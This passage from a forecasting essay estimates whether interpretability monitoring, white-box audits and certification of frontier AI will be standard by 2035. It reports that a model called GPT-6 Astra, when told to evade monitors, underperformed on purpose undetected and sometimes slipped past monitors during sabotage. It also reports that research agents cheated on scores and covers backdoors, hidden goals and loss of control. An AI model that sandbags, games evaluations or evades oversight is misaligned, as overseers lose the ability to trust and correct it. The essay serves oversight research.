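The reply to the sixth reason is also only partial. Amodei compares interpretability to the hidden test set that researchers use to check a trained model, which no longer works as a check if they train on it. He also warns against consulting the tools too often during one training run, because each correction gives the training process a little information about what the tools detect. A developer that follows this advice gets fewer chances to fix problems, which will be hard to accept when a release is due.

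A better objection to Nanda is that behavioural tests may be less reliable than they seem. Developers work hard to make a released model's answers sound friendly and honest, but researchers don't do that for most of the faulty models they build for experiments. Asking a model about its goals may therefore work better in the laboratory than on a commercial product. And if a safe model and a dangerous one behaved identically in every test anyone could run, researchers could tell them apart only by examining their internals. Interpretability might therefore be necessary for some risks, which is compatible with Nanda's claim that it won't be sufficient.

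He would use interpretability as one layer among several. Suppose a behavioural audit catches 58% of faults and an interpretability tool catches 15%. If the two miss faults independently, they catch 64% together, so even a weak tool is worth having. If the tool catches only faults that the audit also catches, the total stays at 58%. Reaching 99.9% would take eight independent methods that each caught 58%, and it is hard to think of eight that wouldn't miss some of the same faults.

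Nanda is least sure what will happen if AI systems start doing the research. Huge numbers of capable automated researchers might inspect every feature in a model or find a method nobody has thought of, and he doesn't feel able to predict the result. This is a big exception for a forecast that runs to 2035.

His central claim can't be tested until superintelligent systems exist, but some of his practical suggestions have already fared well. He proposed low-compute probes as a first layer that triggers a more compute-intensive check, and Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have since built or tested something similar. He also expected interpretability to help explain strange behaviour, as it did when Claude Opus 4.6 answered English questions in Russian. He was more hopeful about reading a model's chain of thought, which he considered an easier way to make progress. That was reasonable advice in 2025,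 but it looks less safe now.

### Google DeepMind's change of direction

In December 2025, Nanda's team acted on a similar view when it moved away from reverse-engineering whole models. Nanda (2025) argued in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that each project should have a proxy task, a measurable task that stands in for a real safety goal. One example is reducing a model's awareness that it is being tested. In Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet, adjusting the activations in one direction did this better than more complex methods.

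Proxy tasks partly solve the problem of measuring progress. A researcher may never know whether an explanation of a model is complete, but can see whether an intervention changed the model's behaviour. But success on a proxy may not carry over to the real goal, especially when that goal is to catch a model that is trying to avoid detection.

This change is useful evidence because moving a team takes more commitment than expressing an opinion. It suggests that well-informed people at one leading developer saw more benefit in simple methods. Anthropic took a different approach when it built natural language autoencoders, and Potts would also keep working on deeper methods. Researchers broadly agree that simple probes are useful, but disagree mostly about how much further the field can get by 2035.

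### The "Loss of Oversight" interviews

Forecasts by a few prominent people may not represent the field. *Loss of Oversight*, which UK AISI published on 21 May 2026, draws on interviews with 25 people from developers, governments, charities and universities, as well as a literature review and Taylor and colleagues' own analysis. It identifies more than twenty ways oversight of AI could get worse.

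They rate each problem for likelihood and severity. "Likely" means a 55% to 75% chance that the problem will become as severe as they describe before AI systems fully automate AI research and development. At the highest severity, people would largely lose one way of overseeing models, with no clear substitute.

These ratings are hard to use in a forecast for 2035 because their deadline is full automation, not a calendar date. Two people can accept the same rating and still disagree completely about the next nine years if one expects full automation in 2029 and the other in 2045. The ratings also don't cover systems much more capable than people.

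Taylor and colleagues are more confident about the overall direction than about any single problem. If twenty independent problems each had a 10% chance of becoming serious, the chance of at least one becoming serious would be $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or about 88%. If they all depended on the same cause, it could be as low as 10%. Several probably do share a cause, because more capable models are better at recognising tests, evading monitors and doing work that people can't follow. One recommendation is to find out which monitoring methods are likely to fail together.

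They consider white-box methods promising but not mature enough to compensate if other kinds of oversight weaken. They are more positive about the present. UK AISI thinks existing techniques largely work on current systems, and Taylor, giving his personal view, calls the state of oversight "Not great, not terrible". He thinks auditors can usually find a hidden goal if the model is aware of it. A fault that the model isn't aware of, such as a backdoor that only a particular phrase triggers, is much harder to find.

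The experts disagreed about several things that would affect interpretability's future:

- **Whether models will switch to latent reasoning.** If they do, developers will have a much stronger reason to study activations.
- **Whether monitoring actions and limiting what agents can do will prevent enough harm.** If it does, developers will have less need to know what a model intends.
- **Whether staged temptations reveal anything about real behaviour.** If they don't, a large part of current auditing is weaker than it looks, and auditors will want other evidence.
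- **Whether training models to be honest works outside training.** If it does, asking a model about its conduct could be cheaper than examining its activations.
- **How far models will develop concepts that people don't share.** Explanations in ordinary language would then become less accurate, and researchers would struggle to label the examples that probes learn from.

These disagreements don't all shift the forecast in the same direction. An expert who expects models to reason in latent space and to use concepts alien to humans would predict high demand for interpretability but poor tools for it.

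### GPT-6 Astra as an early test

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, 15 weeks after *Loss of Oversight* appeared. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include anything incriminating.

*Astra is hard to monitor* describes two kinds of test. In the first, OpenAI let Astra reason normally and checked how much its text revealed about misbehaviour. Monitorability fell even in these tests. In the second, OpenAI told Astra to evade the monitors. The model could then deliberately underperform without detection and could sometimes get past internal monitors while carrying out sabotage.

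Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* quotes another finding, that in one evaluation merely telling Astra about a monitor could make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately. Shorter reasoning probably explains only part of the drop in monitorability. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company's finding that monitorability was significantly lower "across most output token lengths", which suggests that Astra's text reveals less even when it is just as long.

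The cause is in dispute. Forkast, a trade publication, attributes the change to recurrent depth, a technique that would let the model do more of its reasoning internally. Axios reports that OpenAI disputes an earlier story about a technique of this kind, and says that the model simply writes out its reasoning less often and that nobody intended this. Forkast also scores how well each model can control its chain of thought, at 16.1% for Sol and 60.9% for Astra, and presents the rise as an improvement. The rise is bad for monitoring, because a model that can control its chain of thought can also keep things out of it.

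Some evidence is reassuring. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text, and infers that evasion may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This fits Nanda's 2025 argument that a model working at the limit of its ability probably has to write down its intermediate steps. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) also found that training a model to reason more briefly needn't make it harder to monitor. But that study used models too small to complete the long agent tasks where hidden aims are the main worry.

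OpenAI also reports that Astra behaves better than Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misconduct. Here too, fewer flags could partly reflect weaker monitoring, and OpenAI's other results make that more plausible. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to explain that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability, and that readers should consider it together with the limits of monitoring.

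Astra's results support the direction that Taylor and colleagues predicted. They aren't a demanding test of that prediction, because *Chain of Thought Monitorability* had already warned in July 2025 that this evidence was fragile, and some of the people interviewed worked at frontier developers and may have seen the problem coming. The results also come from one company and provide little evidence of how severe the decline will become.

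Taylor and his co-authors had also written that developers could probably have prevented some past failures by using techniques they already had. The Hugging Face attack in July supports this, because it began in evaluations where OpenAI hadn't switched on its misconduct monitors.

### Does weaker evidence from text help interpretability?

Weaker evidence from text increases interest in the alternatives. After testing Astra, OpenAI stressed the need for ways to audit a model that go beyond its chain of thought, and by the end of October it was using activation probes as the first layer of its monitoring. But its more immediate response was to monitor more text, by extending misconduct monitoring to all customer tool use with Astra, which it says takes significant computing power. A company with a product to release will usually turn first to a method it already knows how to run, even when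 that method is getting worse.

Less informative text can also make probes less effective, because OpenAI's probes pass their cases to a reviewing model that reads text. If 81% of misconduct reaches this reviewer and it recognises 80% of those cases, the system catches about 65% of all misconduct. If less revealing text lowers the reviewer's rate to 40%, the system catches about 32%, and even a perfect probe would raise this only to 40%. Anthropic's design should be less vulnerable, because the probe's score counts in the final decision.

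Researchers also use a model's written reasoning to check their probes. They often read it to learn whether the model meant to deceive someone, which they need to know to label examples. If the reasoning stops revealing intentions, they will need probes more but have fewer trustworthy examples to build them with. This is a good reason to collect labelled activations now, while the reasoning is still fairly informative, although new models will eventually make them outdated.

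Interpretability also has competitors. Many of the experts Taylor and colleagues interviewed thought that training models to be honest and forthcoming could become a central part of oversight as chain-of-thought evidence weakens. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) cites earlier findings that a model predicts its own behaviour better than other models do, though training it to do so doesn't always preserve that advantage. Developers may well prefer self-reports because they are easy to obtain and read, but self-reports depend on the honesty that an auditor is trying to establish.

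Studies of agents' internals are at an early stage. *Rogue AI agents and the call for white box monitoring* describes classifiers that read the activations of open models just before an agent uses a software tool, and estimate whether the tool is necessary and how risky it is. Encouragingly, the classifiers rely partly on features related to passwords and account access. But the researchers don't claim that the classifiers would have caught a recent case of deception or could fully explain an agent's decisions.

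The decline in chain-of-thought evidence should make little difference to the 2035 forecast for monitoring. A misuse probe can meet that criterion, and a user's request for help with a weapon is just as readable as before. The decline should bring forward the adoption of white-box audits, because auditors need new leads and the criterion doesn't require a high detection rate. It could delay certification, since a certifier needs evidence strong enough to support a public guarantee and would have to rely more on weaker sources.

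### Surveys, models and the limits of opinion

Quantitative forecasts of oversight are recent. EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability* models what it calls the oversight race, and its researchers knew of no earlier attempt to do so quantitatively. They describe the model as a proof of concept for one part of an early warning system and invite criticism from safety experts. A model like this can show which assumptions matter most, but its outputs still depend on people's best guesses about the world, so they shouldn't be counted as independent of forecasts from experts who supplied similar guesses.

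Other predictions vary in how easy they are to check. According to Axios, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that models' thoughts would continue to get harder to monitor, a prediction with no date or threshold. *Astra is hard to monitor* is bolder, giving very high odds that within a year chain-of-thought monitoring will no longer serve the purpose developers now rely on it for. That year ends in September 2027, but people will disagree about whether the prediction came true unless someone first defines that purpose.

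Better data would help forecasters. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that frontier developers regularly publish a small set of indicators so that independent evaluators can follow the trend. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has also recommended standards for measuring monitorability and using it in decisions about development and deployment. If several developers reported the same measures, forecasters could predict whether a score would fall below a given level by a given date. Interpretability needs similar measures, such as the share of naturally occurring faults that white-box audits find.

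Interviews are good for identifying risks and learning why experts disagree, but they can't provide a precise probability. Even if UK AISI had chosen its 25 experts at random, a view held by half of them could be held by anywhere from about 30% to 70% of the wider field. UK AISI instead sought out people who work on these problems, who may consider them more important than other researchers do. Many of them also read the same papers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among 25 independent judgements would be.

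Self-interest affects nearly everyone here. Amodei's company sells AI models and wants to sell interpretability, OpenAI has to justify releasing Astra, and UK AISI was recruiting researchers for the kind of work its report recommends. Statements that go against the speaker's interest deserve somewhat more weight. For example, Nanda lowered expectations for a field he had helped popularise, and OpenAI published results that made its own flagship model look harder to oversee.

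A useful survey would ask about monitoring, audits and certification separately, since an expert could reasonably give them dates decades apart. It would give everyone the same definitions and ask how likely each practice is by the end of 2035, because experts asked when interpretability will "work" would each interpret the word differently. It would also ask what share of the leading developers will adopt each practice. Interpretability researchers know a lot about whether a method works, but they may have no special insight into whether four competing companies will use it and publish the results.

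## How to put the evidence into a forecast

A single date for when interpretability becomes standard would hide most of what experts disagree about. One expert may doubt the science, while another doubts that companies will publish anything. A forecaster can separate these doubts by listing, for each use of interpretability, the conditions that must all hold by the end of 2035, then estimating the probability of each and multiplying the probabilities.

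### Conditions for each use

Monitoring and audits each need a method that works well enough for the purpose, at a price developers will pay. Four of the five leading developers must then use it on the required share of their traffic or releases and publish evidence that they do. Certification also needs a published standard that requires certifiers to examine a model's internals, and a law or large buyer that gives developers a reason to apply.

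How well the method has to work depends on how it is used. A misuse probe can pass unclear cases to a language model, and an auditor can check a lead by other means, but a certifier has to vouch for a model after finding nothing.

For three conditions A, B and C, the chance that all of them hold is

$$P(A)\times P(B\mid A)\times P(C\mid A,B)$$

where the bar means "given that". Each estimate assumes that the earlier conditions already hold, so the estimate for adoption of white-box audits should assume that good, affordable audit tools exist.

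| Condition | Most useful evidence | Main weakness of that evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A method that works well enough | Probe studies and auditing games | Researchers planted nearly all the faults |
| Affordable operation | Anthropic's estimate of about 1% more compute for its monitor | Nobody has published the cost of a full white-box audit |
| Use by four of five developers | The deployment record and the histories of recorders | Only three developers are known to use probes |
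| Published evidence | The terms of recent outside reviews | Companies could become more open or more secretive |
| A standard that covers internals (certification only) | Common Criteria and ISO management standards | Neither concerns the inside of an AI model |
| A requirement or strong incentive (certification only) | Laws in Europe and Illinois, and government purchasing | No government has asked for such a certificate |

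Forecasters can easily overlook publication because it has nothing to do with whether a method works. METR's recent 11-week study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research shows how difficult publication can be. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, though METR could freely share its main conclusions. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details could help other companies go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

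A white-box audit on the same terms could still meet the 2035 criterion, which requires only the outsiders' names, methods and main findings, so developers can keep much else secret.

### Turning a historical lag into a probability

The histories of recorders and certificates give lags in years, while a forecast needs the chance of adoption by a fixed date. The simplest way to convert one into the other is to assume that a method has the same chance $h$ of becoming standard in every year that it hasn't yet done so. The chance that it is still not standard after $t$ years is then $(1-h)^t$. If the median lag is $m$ years, that chance is one half when $t=m$, so $1-h = 2^{-1/m}$ and

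$$P(\text{standard within } t \text{ years}) = 1-2^{-t/m}$$

The end of 2035 is ten years after January 2026, when Google had probes in production. If the median lag is 12 years, the chance that interpretability becomes standard by then is $1-2^{-10/12}$, or about 44%, which is about 5.6% a year. Twelve years is close to the 11.5-year median from counting car recorders once and accepting voluntary use as adoption. A median of 6 years gives about 69%, and one of 17 years gives about 33%. The choice of reference class therefore affects the forecast far more than refining the formula would.

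With a constant rate, a method that hasn't been adopted yet is no more likely to be adopted next year than it was this year. If it still hasn't been adopted by the end of 2026, nine years remain, and the 44% chance falls to about 41%.

Assuming a constant rate can badly overstate the chance of early adoption when adoption needs several steps in order. Suppose it needs two, each with its own constant rate, and the overall median is still 12 years. The chance of adoption within three years is then about 7%, compared with 16% under a single constant rate. The estimates are closer near the median, at 41% and 44% by ten years. The problem is worse for certification because there is no working scheme yet from which to measure the lag. If one began in January 2033 and the median lag from then was five years, the chance of adoption by the end of 2035 would be about 34%, before allowing for the possibility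 that no scheme exists by then.

The formula also implies that every method eventually becomes standard, but cockpit image recorders suggest that some never do. If half of all methods never become standard and the other half have a median lag of 6 years, a method has a 34% chance of becoming standard within ten years. If it hasn't by then, there is a 76% chance that it never will. The estimated chance that it becomes standard in the next year therefore falls the longer it goes without doing so, even though the method itself hasn't changed.

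Finally, a lag measures how long people take to first adopt a practice, but the 2035 criteria measure what developers are doing at particular times. If a practice became standard in 2030 and had a 5% chance of being dropped each year, it would have only a 77% chance of still being in use in 2035.

### When one event affects several steps

The conditions aren't independent, since one event could affect several of them. The clearest example is a serious AI incident, which could bring money for research, lead a standards body to act and make governments less patient with voluntary schemes.

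To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a serious incident has a 40% chance of happening in time to affect certification. Certification requires three successive steps, each more likely after an incident.

| Step | Chance with an incident | Chance without one | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers validate a test | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.52 |
| A standards body adopts it | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.42 |
| Four of five developers obtain the certificate | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.46 |
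| All three | 0.294 | 0.036 | |

The correct calculation keeps the two cases separate until the end:

$$0.4\times0.294 + 0.6\times0.036 \approx 0.14$$

Multiplying the averages gives $0.52\times0.42\times0.46$, or about 10%. This is too low because success at one step is evidence that the incident happened, which makes the later steps more likely. If researchers validate a test, the chance that there was an incident rises from 40% to 54%, and the chance that a standards body adopts the test rises from 42% to 46%. If the body adopts it, the chance of an incident rises to 70%, and the chance of the last step rises from 46% to 58%. Multiplying 0.52, 0.46 and 0.58 gives 14% again. Each estimate in the chain therefore has to assume that the earlier steps succeeded.

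About 84% of the 14% probability comes from the case where a serious incident happens. The forecast should therefore roughly double, to 29%, after such an incident, and fall to about 4% if the forecaster becomes sure that none is coming.

Something like this may have begun in 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* connects the year's hacking incidents to Amodei's call for a slowdown. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei proposed principles for legislation and wrote that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on "how well we can look inside it".

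The Anthropic CEO's proposals could affect several conditions at once. Government agencies or licensed third parties would carry out compulsory tests, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* adds that the government could block models it judged unsafe, and that independent evaluators inside the companies would have "employee-like access". A licensed tester whose verdict can stop a release is close to a certifier. But such testers could work for years before anyone decided whether they had to examine activations.

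The proposals also include a wait of 60 to 90 days before developers use a more capable model to improve its successors. That is long enough for the 20 working days that the EU Code suggests as a minimum for most evaluations, but the 14-day wait that Anthropic plans to try voluntarily is not. However, Trump has warned that strict rules could slow American progress, while Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI. The chance of a federal requirement has probably risen since the summer, but it is still low.

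### How fast AI itself improves

Forecasts of AI progress disagree so much that averaging them isn't very useful. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects a "superhuman AI researcher", meaning AI that a company would rather rely on alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that such AI will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

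The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, got very different answers in April and May 2026. It asked when most of its panel would agree that artificial general intelligence existed. It defined this as a commercially available system that is better than 90% of professionals at nearly all the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100 and, if it did, a median date of 2050 and a 25% chance by 2039. Multiplying the median 80% and 25% gives a rough estimate of a 20% chance by 2039, and a lower chance by 2035.

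Definitions don't explain the gap between the two groups' forecasts, because Lifland and colleagues use the harder standard and still expect AI to meet it decades sooner. They define AI that can automate all white-collar work as AI that is better than top human experts at virtually everything, while the other group's standard is the 90th percentile.

Timing explains some of the gap, because the survey came before METR's November report. METR estimated that scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and that AI caused most of the acceleration. That report influenced the AI Futures forecasts more than anything else did, which is heavy reliance on one source. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis of the benchmarks,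 and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR warned that its index covers easily verified tasks and may overstate the real gain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

Neither group's record settles the matter. The institute's median expert expected the best model to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured 3.1 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos. That suggests the panel was too cautious, at least about the near term.

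The AI Futures forecasts, by contrast, change a lot. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their timelines had shortened only slightly and that they felt somewhat more confident. Three months later, they reported that even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of the acceleration they now inferred from METR's work.

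In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and advises people to have plans that work whether progress is fast or slow. A forecaster can likewise estimate each criterion separately for fast and slow progress, then weight the results. The estimates below are judgements made for this forecast, and they give the two scenarios equal weight.

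| Criterion | AI does most AI research by the end of 2030 | It doesn't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 42% | 38% | 40% |
| Audits | 25% | 15% | 20% |
| Certification | 7% | 3% | 5% |

The monitoring forecast barely changes because fast progress could make the outcome either more or less likely. A developer whose AI speeds up its own research could leave competitors more than a year behind, and the criterion excludes any company that far back. If only Google, Anthropic and OpenAI remained, no fourth developer would be needed, although all three would then have to qualify. But fast progress could also end in a loss of control, after which nobody would publish monitoring statistics. Mowshowitz considers such a loss of control unlikely but realistic as early as 2027.

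Audits and certification gain more because they depend on research that AI might accelerate. How much they gain depends on whether AI helps interpretability research as much as it helps make models more capable.

### Whether AI speeds up interpretability too

The best evidence that AI can do safety research on its own comes from August 2026, when researchers in an Anthropic fellowship programme had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct ten faults in small open models. The faults included flattery, deception and giving in to jailbreaks. Each agent read the literature, proposed a way of training the model, trained it for about half an hour on one chip, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, measured success on each benchmark as

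$$\frac{\text{score after training}-\text{score before}}{\text{perfect score}-\text{score before}}$$

and took the geometric mean across three to five benchmarks for each fault. A method that failed to improve one of them scored zero overall, which made it hard to succeed by exploiting a single test.

Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. They also worked on a benchmark the agents never saw and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8 for about 60 hours and closed 65% of the gap on an automated behavioural audit. Anthropic's full alignment training closed 72% in the released version.

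The agents beat the best ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, but this is less impressive than it sounds. The researchers had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result. The agents' figure was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, a selection that favours lucky ones. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. Cost is a stronger argument for automation, since an agent cost about $4 an hour and a human researcher $150.

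The agents sometimes adjusted a model's activations to produce better training examples, but none of this was interpretability research. The work succeeded because every attempt got a quick, fairly trustworthy score. Another version of the paper has a more accurate title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026).

Some interpretability work can be scored automatically. An agent can try thousands of probe designs against labelled requests, as Google's AlphaEvolve did, or test auditing tools on models with planted faults. But nobody can score an explanation of a frontier model's goals. Automated research should therefore help most with probes that detect misuse, which already work, and least with the verified explanations and reliable clean results that certification needs.

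Cheating would also be harder to catch when interpretability researchers are looking for natural faults that nobody has discovered, because they have no hidden tests for them. In the study by Chen and colleagues, a monitor confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of those, the agent reran the same method to try for a higher score. Hidden tests let the researchers limit the effect of cheating, and no cheating attempt became a reported method.

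A simple calculation shows how much the slow parts matter. If AI makes a share $a$ of the work $s$ times faster and leaves the rest alone, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-a)+a/s}$$

Suppose a reliable white-box audit would take six years at today's pace: two for experiments and four for collecting naturally faulty models, checking results and negotiating access. If AI made only the experiments ten times faster, the project would still take 4.2 years, which is 1.4 times faster overall. Capability research has slow parts too, such as large training runs, but developers can measure most of its results with benchmarks. Chen and colleagues expect that alignment may improve more slowly than capability for this reason, especially when a fault appears only after an agent has worked for days.

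The main exception would be if AI systems became good enough to invent the missing tests, which could happen well before 2035 on Lifland and colleagues' timeline. People would still have to decide whether to trust those systems' judgement about other AI systems. They might use it to find leads for an audit long before they accepted it as grounds for a certificate.

### If the next architecture breaks the tools

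Some of today's tools depend more than others on the design of today's models. A probe needs only labelled examples and activations that carry the relevant information, so it would probably still work after a change to latent reasoning. A natural language autoencoder would need retraining, and perhaps a new way to choose which activations to read. Researchers might have to redo a verified explanation of a mechanism from scratch.

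Models that keep learning while in use would cause more trouble than any new kind of layer. Their weights would change from day to day, as if under continual fine-tuning, and even light fine-tuning ruined some of Duan's probes. Developers could respond by constantly testing and retraining probes, but a certificate for "the version in service" would make little sense if that version lasted only a few hours.

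The timing of a change matters as much as its size. If, for illustration, each year has a 10% chance of a change in architecture that breaks existing tools, the chance of at least one over nine years is 61%. But a developer that can rebuild its probes in three months fails the monitoring criterion only if the change comes in roughly the last three months before the test period, which has a chance of about 3%. An audit tool that takes two years to rebuild has a 19% chance of being unavailable when the audit period begins, and a certification scheme that takes five years has a 41% chance. Tools that researchers can rebuild quickly are therefore very valuable, even if they explain less.

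### Estimates for the three criteria

The estimates below are again this forecast's own judgements. Each assumes that the conditions above it in the table hold. The results are rounded to the nearest 5%.

| Condition | Monitoring | Audits | Certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| A method works well enough | 97% | 90% | 50% |
| Developers can afford it | 98% | 95% | 60% |
| A standard requires examination of internals | Not needed | Not needed | 45% |
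| A law or large buyer gives a strong reason | Not needed | Not needed | 50% |
| Four of five developers do it at the required scale | 70% | 40% | 70% |
| They publish the evidence | 60% | 60% | Included above |
| All conditions hold | 40% | 20% | 5% |

For monitoring, the conditions that come before publication give a probability of about 67%, close to the 69% from a median lag of six years. The forecast falls to 40% entirely because of doubts about disclosure, which no current law requires. The list of developers in 2035 may also include two from China, or others with little reason to publish in the form the criterion requires.

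The 40% probability for the use of white-box audits is low because four companies would have to open most of their flagship models to outsiders for two years running, and because behavioural tests may remain good enough for most release decisions. But auditors don't need to find every fault, and supervised access is technically easy to arrange.

The probability of certification is well below the 14% in the invented example because more has to go right. A test must be good enough for a standards body to adopt and quick enough to repeat whenever the model changes, and developers need a reason to take it. Each estimate is the chance that a step succeeds if the earlier ones do, so causes that affect more than one step are already included.

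The ranges come from changing the single assumption that matters most for each criterion.

| Criterion | Estimate | Range | Assumption that moves it most | Values that give the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 40% | 20–60% | Four developers publish what their probes cover | 30% to 90% |
| Audits | 20% | 10–40% | Four developers let outsiders examine internals before most releases | 20% to 80% |
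| Certification | 5% | 1–9% | A law or large buyer gives developers a strong reason to apply | 10% to 95% |

A reader who disagrees with an estimate can replace it and multiply again. For example, someone who thinks competition will push companies towards openness could reasonably put monitoring near 60% while keeping the other estimates.

If the three outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one happens by the deadline would be about 54%. They probably aren't, because the same laws and incidents would make all of them more likely. In the extreme case, where audits and certification succeed only if monitoring does, the chance would be 40%.

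### Dates that should change the forecast

Several events over the next few years will test particular assumptions.

| Date | What to look for | What should change |
|---|---|---|
| Winter 2026–27 | Anthropic's own report on its pace of progress, which McCandlish promised in November | More weight on the fast world if it supports METR's estimate with evidence that outsiders can check |
| During 2027 | A review of the EU Code that makes access to activations a normal part of outside evaluation | Raise audits, most of all if developers must also publish a summary |
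| End of 2027 | Whether a superhuman AI researcher has arrived, as the AI Futures Project expects | Shift weight between the fast and slow worlds |
| End of 2027 | Whether Anthropic can reliably detect most model problems, tested on natural faults | Raise audits and certification if it can, and lower them slightly if it can't |
| 2028 and 2029 | The first Illinois audits, which can start on 1 January 2028 | Raise monitoring if the reports verify how much traffic probes cover |
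| March 2028 | Whether OpenAI has the automated AI researcher it is aiming for | If it has, check whether interpretability results speed up as well |
| End of 2030 | A working scheme that certifies frontier models by examining their internals | Cut certification to about 1% if none exists |
| January 2034 | Whether four developers already give outside auditors access to activations or weights | Cut audits close to zero if they don't, since the test period will have begun |

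Some useful evidence could arrive at any time. The monitoring forecast would rise at once if a fourth developer announced probes on all its customer traffic, or if a regulator asked companies to report their coverage in a standard form. An incident in which a model's text looked harmless but its activations gave a clear warning would raise the forecast for white-box audits more than another good benchmark result would. The certification forecast should fall if frontier models keep learning while in use, unless certifiers have found a way to test them continuously.

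A forecaster should decide in advance how much each possible observation would change the forecast, because the current forecast has to equal the average of the possible later ones, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the first Illinois reports have a 30% chance of verifying how much traffic probes cover, and that this would raise the monitoring forecast from 40% to 55%. If the reports don't verify it, the forecast has to fall to about 34%, since $0.3\times55 + 0.7\times34$ is about 40. Anyone who would raise the forecast to 55% after a detailed report but leave it at 40% after a vague one should have started at 44.5%, since $0.3\times55 + 0.7\times40 = 44.5$.
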